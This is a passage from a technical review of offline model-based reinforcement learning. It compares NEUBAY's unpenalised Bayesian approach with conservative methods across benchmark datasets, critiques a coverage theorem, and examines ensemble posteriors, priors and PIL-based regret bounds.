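That explanation is plausible for training, but it doesn't show that the agent learns the layout during deployment. IQL does well on these mazes with a policy that uses only the current state, so memory isn't necessary for solving them. The collapse more likely happens because NEUBAY trains on 100 different models. If the models differ on where the walls are, a static policy needs one route that works in all of them, and it may never reach the goal and its only reward. An agent with memory can infer which model it is in and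 learn a route for each. Memory would then help in the imagined mazes, even if the agent had little left to discover in the real one.

NEUBAY is also fragile on these tasks. The smallest penalty that Ni and colleagues tried made almost no difference on D4RL locomotion, but it cut the AntMaze average from 43.2 to 5.0, even though the agent kept its memory. A large drop here after one change is therefore weak evidence of that change's usual effect.

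### Whether there is anything to learn in an episode

Adaptation can raise returns only if the dataset leaves open several possibilities that call for different behaviour and the agent can tell them apart early enough to benefit. Locked Doors meets both conditions by design. The locomotion benchmarks probably meet them only weakly, because their datasets are large and were collected on the same simulated robot used for testing.

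Static policies can also correct many mistakes without remembering them. If a robot's push has less effect than the model predicted, the next state reflects this and the policy can respond. Memory helps only when the best action in a state depends on what happened before. A locked door is an example, because the agent stands in the same place before and after trying the handle.

In their position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves through interaction. They propose drawing test environments from a distribution, letting the agent keep its history over several episodes in each one, and reporting the return for every episode. Some datasets would contain only a few examples of a valuable action and others none, and only some of the test environments would match the data.

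Reporting each episode's return separately would make adaptation visible. If the environment doesn't change, a static policy has the same expected return in the last episode as in the first, so a consistent rise across episodes must come from what the agent has learned.

A longer test can also change which policy is best. When the known arm of a slot machine pays 0.9, a ten-pull trial of the unseen arm earns 4 less on average than pulling the known arm. If the gambler keeps the unseen arm only after ten successes, each later pull gains about 0.0015 on average. The trial makes up its loss only after about 2,650 pulls, or 27 episodes of 100. In a benchmark with single episodes, the trial would lower the average score.

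### A test that isolates adaptation

The NEUBAY ablation removes memory from both training and deployment, so it cannot show whether memory matters in one or the other. A cleaner test would train a policy with memory and disable the memory only during deployment. For APE-V, this only requires keeping the belief at equal weights for the whole episode. The policy has trained on many random beliefs, so a fixed belief is not an unfamiliar input. Any drop in return would measure the value of updating the belief.

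A recurrent policy is harder to test. Clearing its memory at every step would give the network inputs unlike any in its training, such as a robot in mid-stride paired with the blank memory of an episode's start. The return might then fall even if the policy had never used its memory to learn about the environment.

Replacing the history would be a better control than erasing it. The experimenter could run the policy in one simulated environment with a history recorded in another, chosen to end in a similar state. A second group of runs would use a history from a different episode in the correct environment. Both groups would get complete, realistic histories, but only the first group's would give misleading evidence about the environment. If the policy adapts, the misleading histories should lower its return more, and the gap should grow as the two environments become less alike. If both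 kinds of history gave the same return, the policy would be using its memory for something other than identifying the environment.

The effect of the training objective needs to be tested separately from the effect of memory. This would take four agents, one for each combination of penalty or no penalty and memory or no memory, with the same world models, rollout lengths and tuning budget. Running them on tasks that leave different amounts to discover during deployment, from standard HalfCheetah to something like Locked Doors, would show how much each choice contributes and where the two work only in combination, as they do on the slot machine.

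## Which datasets favour which approach

Datasets differ in what they leave uncertain about the environment. This uncertainty affects both whether an agent has anything to learn during an episode and how likely it is to overestimate the value of an unfamiliar action. The right amount of pessimism may therefore vary between datasets, and it may be zero for some.

### Broad data without pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning began without conservatism. Its classic method, fitted Q-iteration, applies ordinary Q-learning to a fixed dataset, and it worked on small problems with good coverage. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) showed that offline Q-learning without conservatism could also work at scale. Its dataset was everything that DQN, a deep Q-learning agent, had stored while learning to play 60 Atari games, about 50 million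 steps per game. Several recent algorithms, trained only on this data with no penalty for unfamiliar actions, outscored the fully trained DQN agent.

Random Ensemble Mixture keeps several Q-value estimates and averages them at each update, using new random weights that sum to 1. It trains this weighted average to satisfy the Bellman equation. SAC-N instead trains its networks towards the lowest estimate in the ensemble.

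Agarwal and colleagues credit the size and diversity of the data as well as the choice of algorithm. It probably also helped that DQN, which collected the data, had already tried the actions it overrated. The data can therefore correct a new agent that tends to make the same mistakes. Atari games also have at most 18 actions, so a log of this size can include every action in most kinds of situation. A dataset of a million steps from one fixed policy controlling a robot's joints has neither advantage.

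Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) describe two later examples in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, an earlier version of the NEUBAY paper. MuZero Unplugged (2021), which plans with a learned model and has no penalty, did well on 200 million Atari steps and on control tasks with data from the training of near-optimal agents. Yarats and colleagues (2022) collected data with agents that explored without a task to solve. On these varied datasets, ordinary off-policy learning could beat conservative methods.

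Removing pessimism has worked less well on datasets with less coverage. In 2024, Zhai and colleagues reversed MOPO's penalty, so that uncertainty raised the imagined reward. The optimistic version did well on halfcheetah-random but worse on the other D4RL tasks. This fits the theory, in which guarantees for plain value maximisation require the data to cover every candidate policy. Jiang and Xie add that in some environments no dataset could meet this requirement, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

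Schweighofer and colleagues proposed two measures that make such comparisons more precise. Trajectory quality is the normalised average return of the recorded episodes, and state-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applies both to job-shop scheduling, where a program assigns tasks to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Coverage, but not trajectory quality, predicted how well the paper's learning algorithm performed. Data from random schedules worked well because they had broad coverage and still included enough decisions close to those in good schedules.

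*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* attributes the value of poor schedules as training data to two features of scheduling. The reward after each decision matches the final objective exactly, and every schedule takes the same number of steps. A bad schedule is therefore about as informative as a good one, whereas a robot's random movements are much less informative about running. The study examines which data help a learner and does not address whether the learner needs a conservative penalty.

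### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

The evaluation of NEUBAY is the broadest comparison between an unpenalised Bayesian algorithm and conservative ones. The next table compares NEUBAY's average normalised scores with those of the best conservative method that Ni and colleagues name for each benchmark. For Adroit and AntMaze, they name the best model-based method.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
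|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY trails on all four benchmarks, but for different reasons. On D4RL locomotion, the whole gap comes from hopper-medium, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and VIPO scored 107.7. Without that dataset, NEUBAY would lead 82.5 to 81.4. The gap is more general on NeoRL, where VIPO scored higher on seven of the nine datasets.

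The Adroit result is weaker than it looks in the table. ReBRAC, a conservative model-free method, averages 35.2 on Adroit, and behaviour cloning averages 21.5. NEUBAY scores zero on three of the six datasets.

NEUBAY has the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these leads are statistically significant. Four of the seven leads are smaller than two points. The three larger leads are on walker2d-random (34.1, against 27.9 for the next-best method), walker2d-medium (106.4 against 95.5) and one of the Adroit hammer tasks (14.4 against 5.0). The lead on walker2d-medium is uncertain because NEUBAY's score had a standard deviation of 23.0 over six training runs, or a standard error of about 9.

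NEUBAY also did better on average than earlier Bayesian-inspired methods, though on D4RL locomotion it beat CBOP, which uses a penalty, by only 0.8 points. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Ni and colleagues say NEUBAY generally matches or surpasses leading conservative algorithms. In the 2026 version, they call it "competitive" with those algorithms, which fits the averages better.

These comparisons are approximate because most of the conservative scores come from earlier papers, which used one to three million updates, while NEUBAY used two million on these robots. The tables also omit ADM-v2, the penalised method of Lin and colleagues, so the gap to the best conservative method may be wider than it appears.

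### Quality or coverage

To find out where NEUBAY does well, Ni and colleagues divided the 33 datasets into three groups:

- **Low quality (11 datasets):** D4RL random, NeoRL Low, the door and hammer tasks in Adroit, and one small AntMaze dataset. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5.
- **Medium quality, moderate coverage (7):** D4RL medium-replay and medium-expert, and one of the Adroit pen datasets. NEUBAY was among the best on 5.
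- **Medium quality, narrow coverage (15):** D4RL medium, NeoRL Medium and High, the other pen dataset and the other five AntMaze datasets. NEUBAY was among the best on 3.

A method counts as "among the best" if a statistical test found no significant difference between it and the top method. Highly variable results can therefore help a method qualify. On hopper-random, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 and the best method 33.4, but NEUBAY's standard deviation was 28.5, so the difference was not significant. Ni and colleagues also say that NEUBAY performed reasonably on 10 of the 11 low-quality datasets. It scored 0.0 on three of the 11, so they must consider at least two of those scores reasonable, presumably because most other methods also scored low on those datasets.

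The groups mix data quality with coverage. The low-quality group contains both D4RL random data, which cover a wide range of actions, and NeoRL Low data, which Ni and colleagues classify as narrow. The published means and standard deviations show which datasets account for the 13 successes, so the next table can separate quality from coverage. It counts D4RL random as broad and uses Ni and colleagues' labels for the rest.

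| | Narrow coverage | Moderate or broad coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low quality** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 11 |
| **Medium quality** | 3 of 15 | 5 of 7 | 8 of 22 |
| **Total** | 5 of 21 | 8 of 12 | 13 of 33 |

NEUBAY's results vary much more with a dataset's coverage than with its quality. It was among the best methods on two thirds of the datasets with moderate or broad coverage, but on only about a quarter of those with narrow coverage. Grouped by quality, it was among the best on 45% of the low-quality datasets and 36% of the medium-quality ones.

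The apparent advantage on low-quality data also depends on how Ni and colleagues separate low from medium quality. They classify five AntMaze datasets as medium quality because their average scores are above 10, but three of these average only 10.5 to 11.3. They acknowledge that all five could count as low quality outside AntMaze. NEUBAY was not among the best on any of the five. If they were reclassified as low quality, NEUBAY would be among the best on 5 of 16 low-quality datasets and 3 of 10 datasets with medium quality and narrow coverage, which are almost the same rate.

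The evidence on coverage is also limited. Ni and colleagues assigned the coverage labels from descriptions of how each dataset was collected and did not measure state-action coverage. All the NeoRL and AntMaze datasets are labelled narrow, so a difficulty specific to those benchmarks would look like an effect of coverage. On D4RL locomotion alone, where the broader and narrow datasets use the same robots, NEUBAY was among the best on six of the nine broader datasets and one of the three narrow ones. This also suggests that NEUBAY does better with broader coverage, but only three of these datasets are narrow.

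Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for data of low quality or moderate coverage. The benchmark scores support the recommendation for moderate coverage but give little support to the one for low quality, which is based mainly on the two-armed bandit with one unseen arm. In the bandit, the agent could try the unseen arm safely and learn its value within a few pulls. A robot with poor data may need hundreds of well-coordinated actions to discover a better way of moving.

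Conservative methods suit datasets with narrow coverage because they need data on only one good policy, which such datasets can supply. An algorithm that averages over models must also evaluate policies outside the dataset, and Ni and colleagues attribute its failures there to models that were badly wrong about unfamiliar states.

### Adding a penalty to the same algorithm

VIPO and NEUBAY differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of pessimism by comparing their scores. Ni and colleagues ran a better test, in which they changed only the penalty in NEUBAY. They subtracted λ times the ensemble's disagreement from every imagined reward and tried five values of λ. In the next table, each row for one type of data averages scores across three robots.

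| Data | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL random | 31.9 | 38.9 | 35.7 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| D4RL medium-replay | 94.0 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 51.2 |
| D4RL medium | 79.7 | 75.4 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 67.1 |
| D4RL medium-expert | 114.9 | 114.5 | 114.1 | 110.0 | 104.6 |
| **All D4RL locomotion** | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL Low | 42.4 | 42.8 | 39.1 | 35.4 | 30.7 |
| NeoRL Medium | 75.8 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 61.7 | 43.6 |
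| NeoRL High | 75.9 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 53.0 |
| **All NeoRL locomotion** | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

On D4RL, a small penalty left the average score almost unchanged, and a large one lowered it considerably. The largest penalty cut the score by 79% on random data but by only 9% on medium-expert data, as we would expect from the bandit. An agent that must stay close to the recorded behaviour will perform poorly if that behaviour is poor, but will lose little if it is expert.

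Dataset quality therefore affects how much harm excessive pessimism does, rather than which algorithm to use. The pattern is less clear on NeoRL, where the largest penalty reduced performance by 28% on Low data, 42% on Medium and 30% on High, although a penalty of 1 slightly helped on High and hurt on the other two.

A penalty of 0.2 barely changes the average D4RL score, but it changes the scores on some datasets substantially, in both directions. It raised the score on hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8, but lowered it on walker2d-medium from 106.4 to 77.9 and on halfcheetah-medium from 78.6 to 70.7. All three datasets have narrow coverage, so coverage alone isn't enough to predict whether a penalty will help. Across the eleven datasets other than hopper-medium, the penalty lowered the average score from 82.5 to 78.1.

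Hopper-random is the other large exception on D4RL. A penalty of 0.04 raised its score from 24.5 to 48.2, even though the Bayesian approach should have an advantage on such low-quality data. Part of this gain may be luck, because the unpenalised score varied widely between runs. In Adroit, a penalty of 1 raised the score on human demonstrations of the pen task from 20.8 to 35.9, but behaviour cloning scored 71.0 on the same data.

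Choosing the best of the five λ values for each D4RL locomotion dataset would give an average of 86.8, compared with 83.6 for VIPO. Selecting the highest of five noisy scores inflates this average, and the two Hopper datasets account for about 94% of the improvement over no penalty. Still, the result suggests that a designer who could choose λ correctly for each dataset should sometimes choose a value above zero, although no single value does noticeably better than zero across the benchmark.

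This is the cleanest evidence on the value of a penalty, but it is biased in favour of λ = 0 because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings to suit the unpenalised algorithm and did not retune them for each penalty. The test also used an algorithm with long rollouts, and a penalty might help more in one with short rollouts, as it does in MOPO.

### Why the mazes go wrong

AntMaze is NEUBAY's worst benchmark and the one where adding a penalty does the most harm. NEUBAY did fairly well in the smallest maze, scoring 66.1 and 74.4 on its two datasets. It scored 12.8 and 19.4 in the medium maze and near zero in the large one, where LEQ scored about 60.

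Ni and colleagues plotted 100 test episodes for each of several failed agents in the medium and large mazes. The ant starts in one corner, with the goal in the opposite corner. Most ants stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls. An agent that never reaches the goal in its imagined episodes has no signal to learn from. Ni and colleagues attribute the failures to too little exploration in the larger mazes and to the difficulty of predicting an ant's movement over many steps when it touches the ground and walls.

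The data probably make the second problem worse. A planner chose the route for every recorded trip and a trained controller followed it, so the trips run along narrow corridors and contain few collisions. The models therefore have little evidence about what happens when an ant touches a wall, even though an agent exploring a maze inside those models will touch walls often.

Adding a penalty does not fix this. The smallest penalty tested reduced the score from 74.4 to 0.8 on one dataset for the small maze and to zero on both datasets for the medium maze. The reason may be the reward, which in these experiments is −1 per step until the ant reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is −100 if the ant never arrives and about −87 if it arrives after 200 steps. If staying near the start incurred no penalty, an average penalty of more than about 0.16 per step along the route would make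 staying there the better choice.

Conservative methods can work well on mazes. LEQ, which leads the model-based comparison, is conservative, and so is IQL, which averages 63 on the six AntMaze datasets. Unlike IQL, model-based methods are also given the rule for when an episode ends, which reveals information about the reward. LEQ applies pessimism to its value estimates, while IQL keeps to recorded actions. Penalising every uncertain step is a different form of pessimism, and it works badly with NEUBAY when the only reward is far away.

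Tuning also strongly affects scores on this benchmark. The paper on LEQ reports a score of zero for MOBILE on all six datasets, while another team tuned MOBILE and got an average of 28.9, the same as NEUBAY's. Park and colleagues designed MAC for long tasks like these, and its success with sequences of recorded actions suggests that improving the model and staying closer to the data may help more here than changing the penalty.

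### Checking the theorem about coverage

Ni and colleagues support their claims about datasets with their theorem on conservative and Bayesian coverage. For a policy π and a model *m*, *C*(π, *m*) is the model's mean squared error on the states and actions π visits, divided by its mean squared error on the dataset. The conservative coefficient *C*(π) is the largest such ratio across models. The Bayesian coefficient *C*_B(π) is the ratio of the two errors after each is averaged over the posterior.

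Let π\* be the best policy for the true environment *m*\*, π_R the policy with the best worst case, and π_B the Bayes-optimal policy. For γ above ½, Theorem 1 states that some dataset, uncertainty set and posterior exist for which, with probability at least δ₀,

$$J(\pi_B, m^*) - J(\pi_R, m^*) > K\left(\sqrt{C(\pi_R)} - \sqrt{\max\big(C_B(\pi^*),\, C_B(\pi_B)\big)}\right)$$

$$K = \frac{8\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathfrak{M}|/\delta_0)}{|D|}}$$

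Here |𝔐| is the number of models and |*D*| is the size of the dataset. If the bracket is positive, the Bayesian policy has a higher return in the true environment than the robust policy. The proof bounds how much the Bayesian policy can lose relative to π\* and constructs an example in which the robust policy must lose more.

The example has two arms and two models. Arm A gives a reward with probability ½ in both models. Arm B gives a reward with probability ½ + ε in the first model, which is the true one, and ½ − ε in the second. The behaviour policy pulls arm B with a small probability β.

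The robust policy takes arm A, because arm B pays less than half the time in the worse model. Both models agree exactly about arm A, so neither has any error where the robust policy goes. For the second model, the errors on arm B cancel and the ratio is

$$C(\pi, m_2) = \frac{\pi(B)\,(2\epsilon)^2}{\beta\,(2\epsilon)^2} = \frac{\pi(B)}{\beta}$$

where π(*B*) is how often the policy pulls arm B. This is zero for the robust policy. (The true model has no error anywhere, so its ratio is 0/0 and contributes nothing.) The proof, however, assumes that the robust policy's coefficient is at least 1 and divides by it to choose β.

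The best policy always pulls arm B, so its ratio is 1/β. Averaging over the posterior doesn't reduce this ratio, because the probability of the second model cancels from the numerator and denominator. If β is 1%, the bracket in the theorem is √0 − √100 = −10, and the inequality allows the Bayesian policy to be worse than the robust one. No policy can pull arm B more often than the best policy does, so the bracket cannot be positive for any policy in this example.

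The problem goes beyond one faulty step. These coefficients measure how badly the models could misjudge a policy. A robust policy tends to go where the models agree, so its own coefficient is usually low. It falls short when the data contain little information about a better policy, and the standard bounds for pessimism depend on the better policy's coefficient rather than its own.

The other argument in the second part is statistical. If ε is small enough, no test on the dataset can reliably distinguish the two models. Any procedure that uses the data to choose a fixed probability of pulling each arm will therefore lose more than ε with probability at least 1/8 in at least one of the two environments. This applies to both static Bayesian and static robust policies, so it cannot show that either is better. A policy with memory can avoid this limit because it can pull arm B during deployment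 and observe the result.

The first part of the proof is sounder, but it assumes that the posterior contains only the models that fit the data best. In the example, one model will usually fit slightly better than the other, so such a posterior would contain only that model, whereas an ordinary posterior would keep some probability on both. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, two models, δ₀ = 1/8, a million samples and rewards between 0 and 1, *K* is about 133, although the discounted sum of rewards cannot exceed 100.

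The Bayesian coefficient cannot exceed the conservative one for the same policy and models. Direct calculation also shows that the Bayesian policy does better on some datasets. Suppose the posterior favours the first model, so that a static Bayesian policy takes arm B. If the first model is true, this policy earns ε/(1 − γ) more than the robust policy, or 10 when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If the second model is true, it earns 10 less. The proof does not establish that the margin between the policies grows with the gap between the two coefficients, so the theorem cannot be used to predict from a dataset's coverage which approach will do better.

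## Whether the posterior can be trusted

A conservative designer who doubts the world models can raise the penalty. The Bayesian objective has no such safeguard, because it treats the models' probabilities as correct. Computing the exact posterior for a neural network is infeasible because it would require averaging over every possible setting of the network's weights, so Bayesian methods depend on how good their approximation is.

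### An ensemble in place of a posterior

NEUBAY's substitute gives each of its *N* trained models the same probability and every other environment none:

$$\hat P(m \mid D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[m = m_n]$$

A true posterior would weight each model by its prior probability and its fit to the data. The models in an ensemble differ mainly because their training starts from different random parameters. Ni and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ensembles capture different modes of the posterior, which are separate groups of parameter settings that fit the data well. But the share of models in a mode need not match that mode's probability.

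The prior for such an ensemble is set implicitly by the network's design, its initial weights and the training procedure. Suppose each reward model for the two-armed slot machine has one adjustable number per arm, which starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. Training on pulls of arm 0 moves that arm's number to about 0.5 and leaves arm 1's unchanged. About 5% of the models then rate arm 1 above arm 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward before training, the better arm stays the same, but about 95% of the models rate arm 1 higher. If the designer instead shifts the recorded rewards to have mean zero, the share is 50%.

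In a real network, the arms share weights, so training on one arm also changes the predictions for the other in ways that are hard to foresee. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) uses a more deliberate technique, randomised priors. In its usual form, each model is the sum of a trained network and a fixed network with random weights. Training makes the sum fit the data, while the fixed network keeps the models different where there is no data. The designer still has to choose the size and shape of those random differences.

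In bandit and robot experiments, Ni and colleagues showed that disagreement within an ensemble tends to rise where data are lacking and predictions get worse. They also cite a 2019 comparison in which Ovadia and colleagues found ensembles robust when test data differ from training data.

But we can't tell from a rank correlation between disagreement and error whether the disagreement is the right size. Suppose the models' estimates for an arm are normally distributed with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. There is then a 16% chance that the arm's value is above 0.5. If the standard deviation were 0.01, that chance would be practically zero, though the ranking of actions by uncertainty could be the same. A conservative method can correct for the scale by changing its penalty coefficient, but the Bayesian objective has no such coefficient.

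### The number of models

A small ensemble can miss a possibility altogether, and training then gives the agent no reason to prepare for it. If the posterior gives a feature of the environment a probability of 10%, 5 independent draws will all miss it 59% of the time, 20 draws will all miss it 12% of the time, and 100 draws will almost never all miss it. If the probability is 1%, those figures rise to 95%, 82% and 37%.

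Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY with smaller ensembles. As before, the Adroit and AntMaze averages leave out the datasets on which the full algorithm scored about zero.

| Benchmark | 100 models | 20 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

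They conclude that 100 models is close to the practical limit of what ensembles can offer on these tasks, but the scores do not establish this. On every benchmark, going from 20 models to 100 brought a larger gain than going from 5 to 20, and they tested no larger ensembles.

The drop in performance with fewer models probably has more than one cause. The ensemble's disagreement also determines when NEUBAY's rollouts stop, and an estimate of disagreement from five models is noisy. Ni and colleagues also tested the smaller ensembles with the settings that had worked best for 100 models. The results show that NEUBAY benefits from a large ensemble, but they don't show how closely 100 models match the true posterior.

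### How much the prior decides

The slot machine with an unseen arm made a good case for the Bayesian agent because the arm's payout had a uniform prior. Now suppose the gambler expects unfamiliar arms to be poor, and gives the payout rate *p* a Beta(1, 9) prior. This is the belief that someone with a uniform prior would hold after seeing eight failures and no successes. Its mean is 0.1, and the chance that the unseen arm beats the known arm, which pays 0.5, is

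$$P(p > 0.5) = (1 - 0.5)^9 = \frac{1}{512} \approx 0.2\%$$

Ten trial pulls would now cost 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 in expectation. They would bring almost no benefit, because even ten successes out of ten would raise the posterior mean only to 0.55, and the chance of that is about 1 in 92,000. Even learning the arm's true payout for free would gain the gambler only about 0.01 over 100 pulls. A single pull costs 0.4, so the Bayes-optimal policy does not try the arm unless more than about 4,000 pulls remain. With 100 pulls, it behaves exactly like a conservative policy.

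The next table gives the expected total over 100 pulls when the gambler's prior is wrong. The gambler with the uniform prior runs the earlier ten-pull trial.

| Gambler's prior | Payouts really uniform | Payouts really Beta(1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60.2 | 45.9 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 50 | 50 |

A gambler who wrongly assumes the uniform prior loses 4.1, while one who wrongly assumes the pessimistic prior loses 10.2. A gambler who is unsure which prior is right should therefore run the trial if the uniform prior has more than about a 29% chance of being right. The pessimistic error is also harder to discover, because even a gambler with a perfect memory gets no evidence about a good arm they never pull, whereas one who tries a poor arm soon sees it fail.

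### Pessimism written as a prior

A Bayesian agent with suitable beliefs can therefore do much of what conservative methods do. In the city example, a Bayesian driver who must commit to one route takes the main road, like the worst-case driver, whenever the probability of a clear side street is below 60%. Similarly, a low prior leads the gambler with 1,000 pulls of arm A and 10 of arm B to pick A.

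Evidence can override a pessimistic prior, but it does not change a penalty based on a fixed ensemble. If the gambler somehow saw nine successes in a row on the unseen arm, the Beta(1, 9) prior would update to a posterior with mean 10/19, or about 0.53, and the gambler would switch to that arm. This difference matters when the agent gets evidence without having to seek it, for example from a few recorded trials or an accident during deployment.

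The prior should come from people who know the field. Physicians may know whether untried treatments tend to be harmful or merely unfashionable, but the algorithm's designer usually does not. The treatments that physicians chose in the dataset may also reflect this knowledge. Fellows and colleagues compute the posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability of each recorded reward and next state, given the action. The formula leaves out the probability of the action. This omission is correct if whoever chose the actions knew nothing about the environment beyond what the dataset records.

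Experts usually know more than that. Suppose the operator of the slot machine could identify the better arm 90% of the time and always pulled arm 0. Under a uniform prior, arm 1 has a 50% chance of being better, but the operator's choice lowers that chance to 10% and the arm's expected payout from 0.5 to 0.3. Even if ten trial pulls revealed the payout exactly, the trial would gain only 0.25 on average over 100 pulls. An algorithm that treats an action missing from the data as unknown ignores this evidence.

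A designer may also choose a prior more pessimistic than their actual beliefs to make the agent safer. The agent will then act cautiously, but its predicted returns will no longer reflect what the designer expects. This makes the posterior less reliable for deciding whether a policy is ready for deployment.

Data can correct a poor prior only where there are data, and only if the prior gives the truth some probability. Suppose a machine pays out 90% of the time on odd days and 10% on even days, but every model in the posterior assumes a constant payout rate. After 1,000 pulls spread over many days, the posterior is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, although the true rate is never near 0.5. This kind of error is called misspecification, and an ensemble would not reveal it because all the models would agree.

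### Choosing settings without the environment

NEUBAY's published scores give an incomplete picture of its posterior, because Ni and colleagues tuned the algorithm by its return in the true environment, which uses information that neither the dataset nor the posterior contains. The conservative baselines were tuned the same way.

Fellows and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) try to remove this step with two methods. SOReL is a Bayesian algorithm that learns a policy and predicts its return from data alone, and TOReL chooses settings for other offline algorithms. Ni and colleagues suggest validating NEUBAY's policies under its posterior in the same way, but leave this to future work.

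Both methods rely on a quantity called the posterior information loss (PIL). For a policy π and a dataset of *N* steps, it is

$$\mathcal{I}_N^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid D)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(m^*(s,a)\,\|\,m(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here *m*\* is the true environment, and ρ_π describes which states and actions π visits there, with more weight on early steps because early errors affect everything that follows. The PIL is the average distance between the true environment and the models in the posterior. It is zero only if all those models are right about the states and actions π visits.

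Suppose the models predict normally distributed rewards and next states with the correct noise level σ. The PIL then splits into two parts, shown here for a single predicted quantity:

$$\mathcal{I}_N^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\left[\frac{(\text{error of the average prediction})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\left[\frac{\text{variance between models}}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

If the posterior is well calibrated, the error term and the variance term should be about equal, because the true environment should look like one more draw from the posterior. If the error term is much larger, the models' predictions are closer to each other than to the truth.

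### A bound on regret

Fellows and colleagues prove a bound on the Bayes-optimal policy's regret, similar in form to the earlier one for teams of agents:

$$\text{regret} \le 2R_{\max}\,\sup_{\pi}\sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\mathcal{I}_N^{\pi}}{1-\gamma}\right)}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return under the posterior, so its true return can be lower than the best policy's only if the posterior's prediction for one of the two is wrong. The regret is therefore at most twice the largest error in any policy's predicted return. That error depends on the total variation distance between the true and predicted histories, which a standard inequality bounds in terms of the KL divergence. The KL divergence between histories is the sum of the divergences at each step, which is why the bound includes division by 1 − γ.

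The bound is very loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible regret once the PIL reaches about 0.003. For normally distributed predictions, this happens when the error and spread together amount to about 8% of the noise's standard deviation. To guarantee regret below 10% of the maximum, the PIL must be below 0.000025.

The bound from Fellows and colleagues also takes the largest PIL over all policies, so it requires accurate models wherever any policy might go. The guarantees for pessimism need good data on only one good policy. This comparison suggests that the Bayesian bound needs more coverage than the pessimistic ones do, although Fellows and colleagues say that coverage affects Bayesian and frequentist methods equally.

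A second theorem describes how regret falls as data accumulate. For a model with *d* parameters, and for large enough *N*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le 2R_{\max}\sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{C\,d}{(1-\gamma)N}\right)} = O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)N}}\right)$$

where *C* is an unknown constant and the last expression treats *R*_max as fixed. Once *N* is large, four times as much data halves the bound. Fellows and colleagues describe this rate of 1/√*N* as the best possible for regular models with a fixed number of parameters, and regard it as a frequentist justification of the Bayesian approach, since it holds for the true environment instead of on average over a prior.

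The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true environment exactly. The expected fit to the data must vary smoothly with the parameters and peak clearly at each of a finite number of best settings. The prior must be continuous and give some probability to every region of the parameter space. Statistics computed from the dataset must also converge to their averages under ρ_π, for example because the data come from the states and actions that the policy would visit.

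The last assumption is the hardest to meet offline. A million pulls of arm 0 provide no information about arm 1, so the posterior's error on arm 1 does not shrink and the 1/√*N* rate does not apply. The requirement of clear peaks is also doubtful for neural networks. Fellows and colleagues themselves expect many parameters to be redundant. Changing a redundant parameter leaves the fit unchanged, which gives a flat ridge instead of a peak.

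Even when the assumptions hold, more data barely lower the bound until the dataset is large. If *C* = 1, γ = 0.99 and the model has 100,000 parameters, the bound stays above the largest possible regret until the dataset has about 35 million steps. Fellows and colleagues accept that such rates have limited practical use because nobody knows the constants, and they recommend monitoring the PIL instead.

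They also extend the theorem to misspecified models. Let ε be the KL divergence that remains with the best available parameters. As the dataset grows without limit, the bound approaches

$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)}$$

plus any loss from failing to find the Bayes-optimal policy. With *C* = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is still 62% of the largest possible regret. More data cannot reduce it.

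### How SOReL chooses its settings

SOReL trains a policy with memory on rollouts in models drawn from an ensemble, much as NEUBAY does. It chooses its settings in this order:

1. Choose the settings for the world models and the ensemble that give the lowest estimated PIL, while keeping its two parts roughly equal.
2. With the models fixed, train a policy for each combination of policy-learning settings.
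3. Run each policy in the models, and keep the one with the highest median return.
4. Report that median as a forecast of the true return, and the spread of returns as a measure of its reliability.

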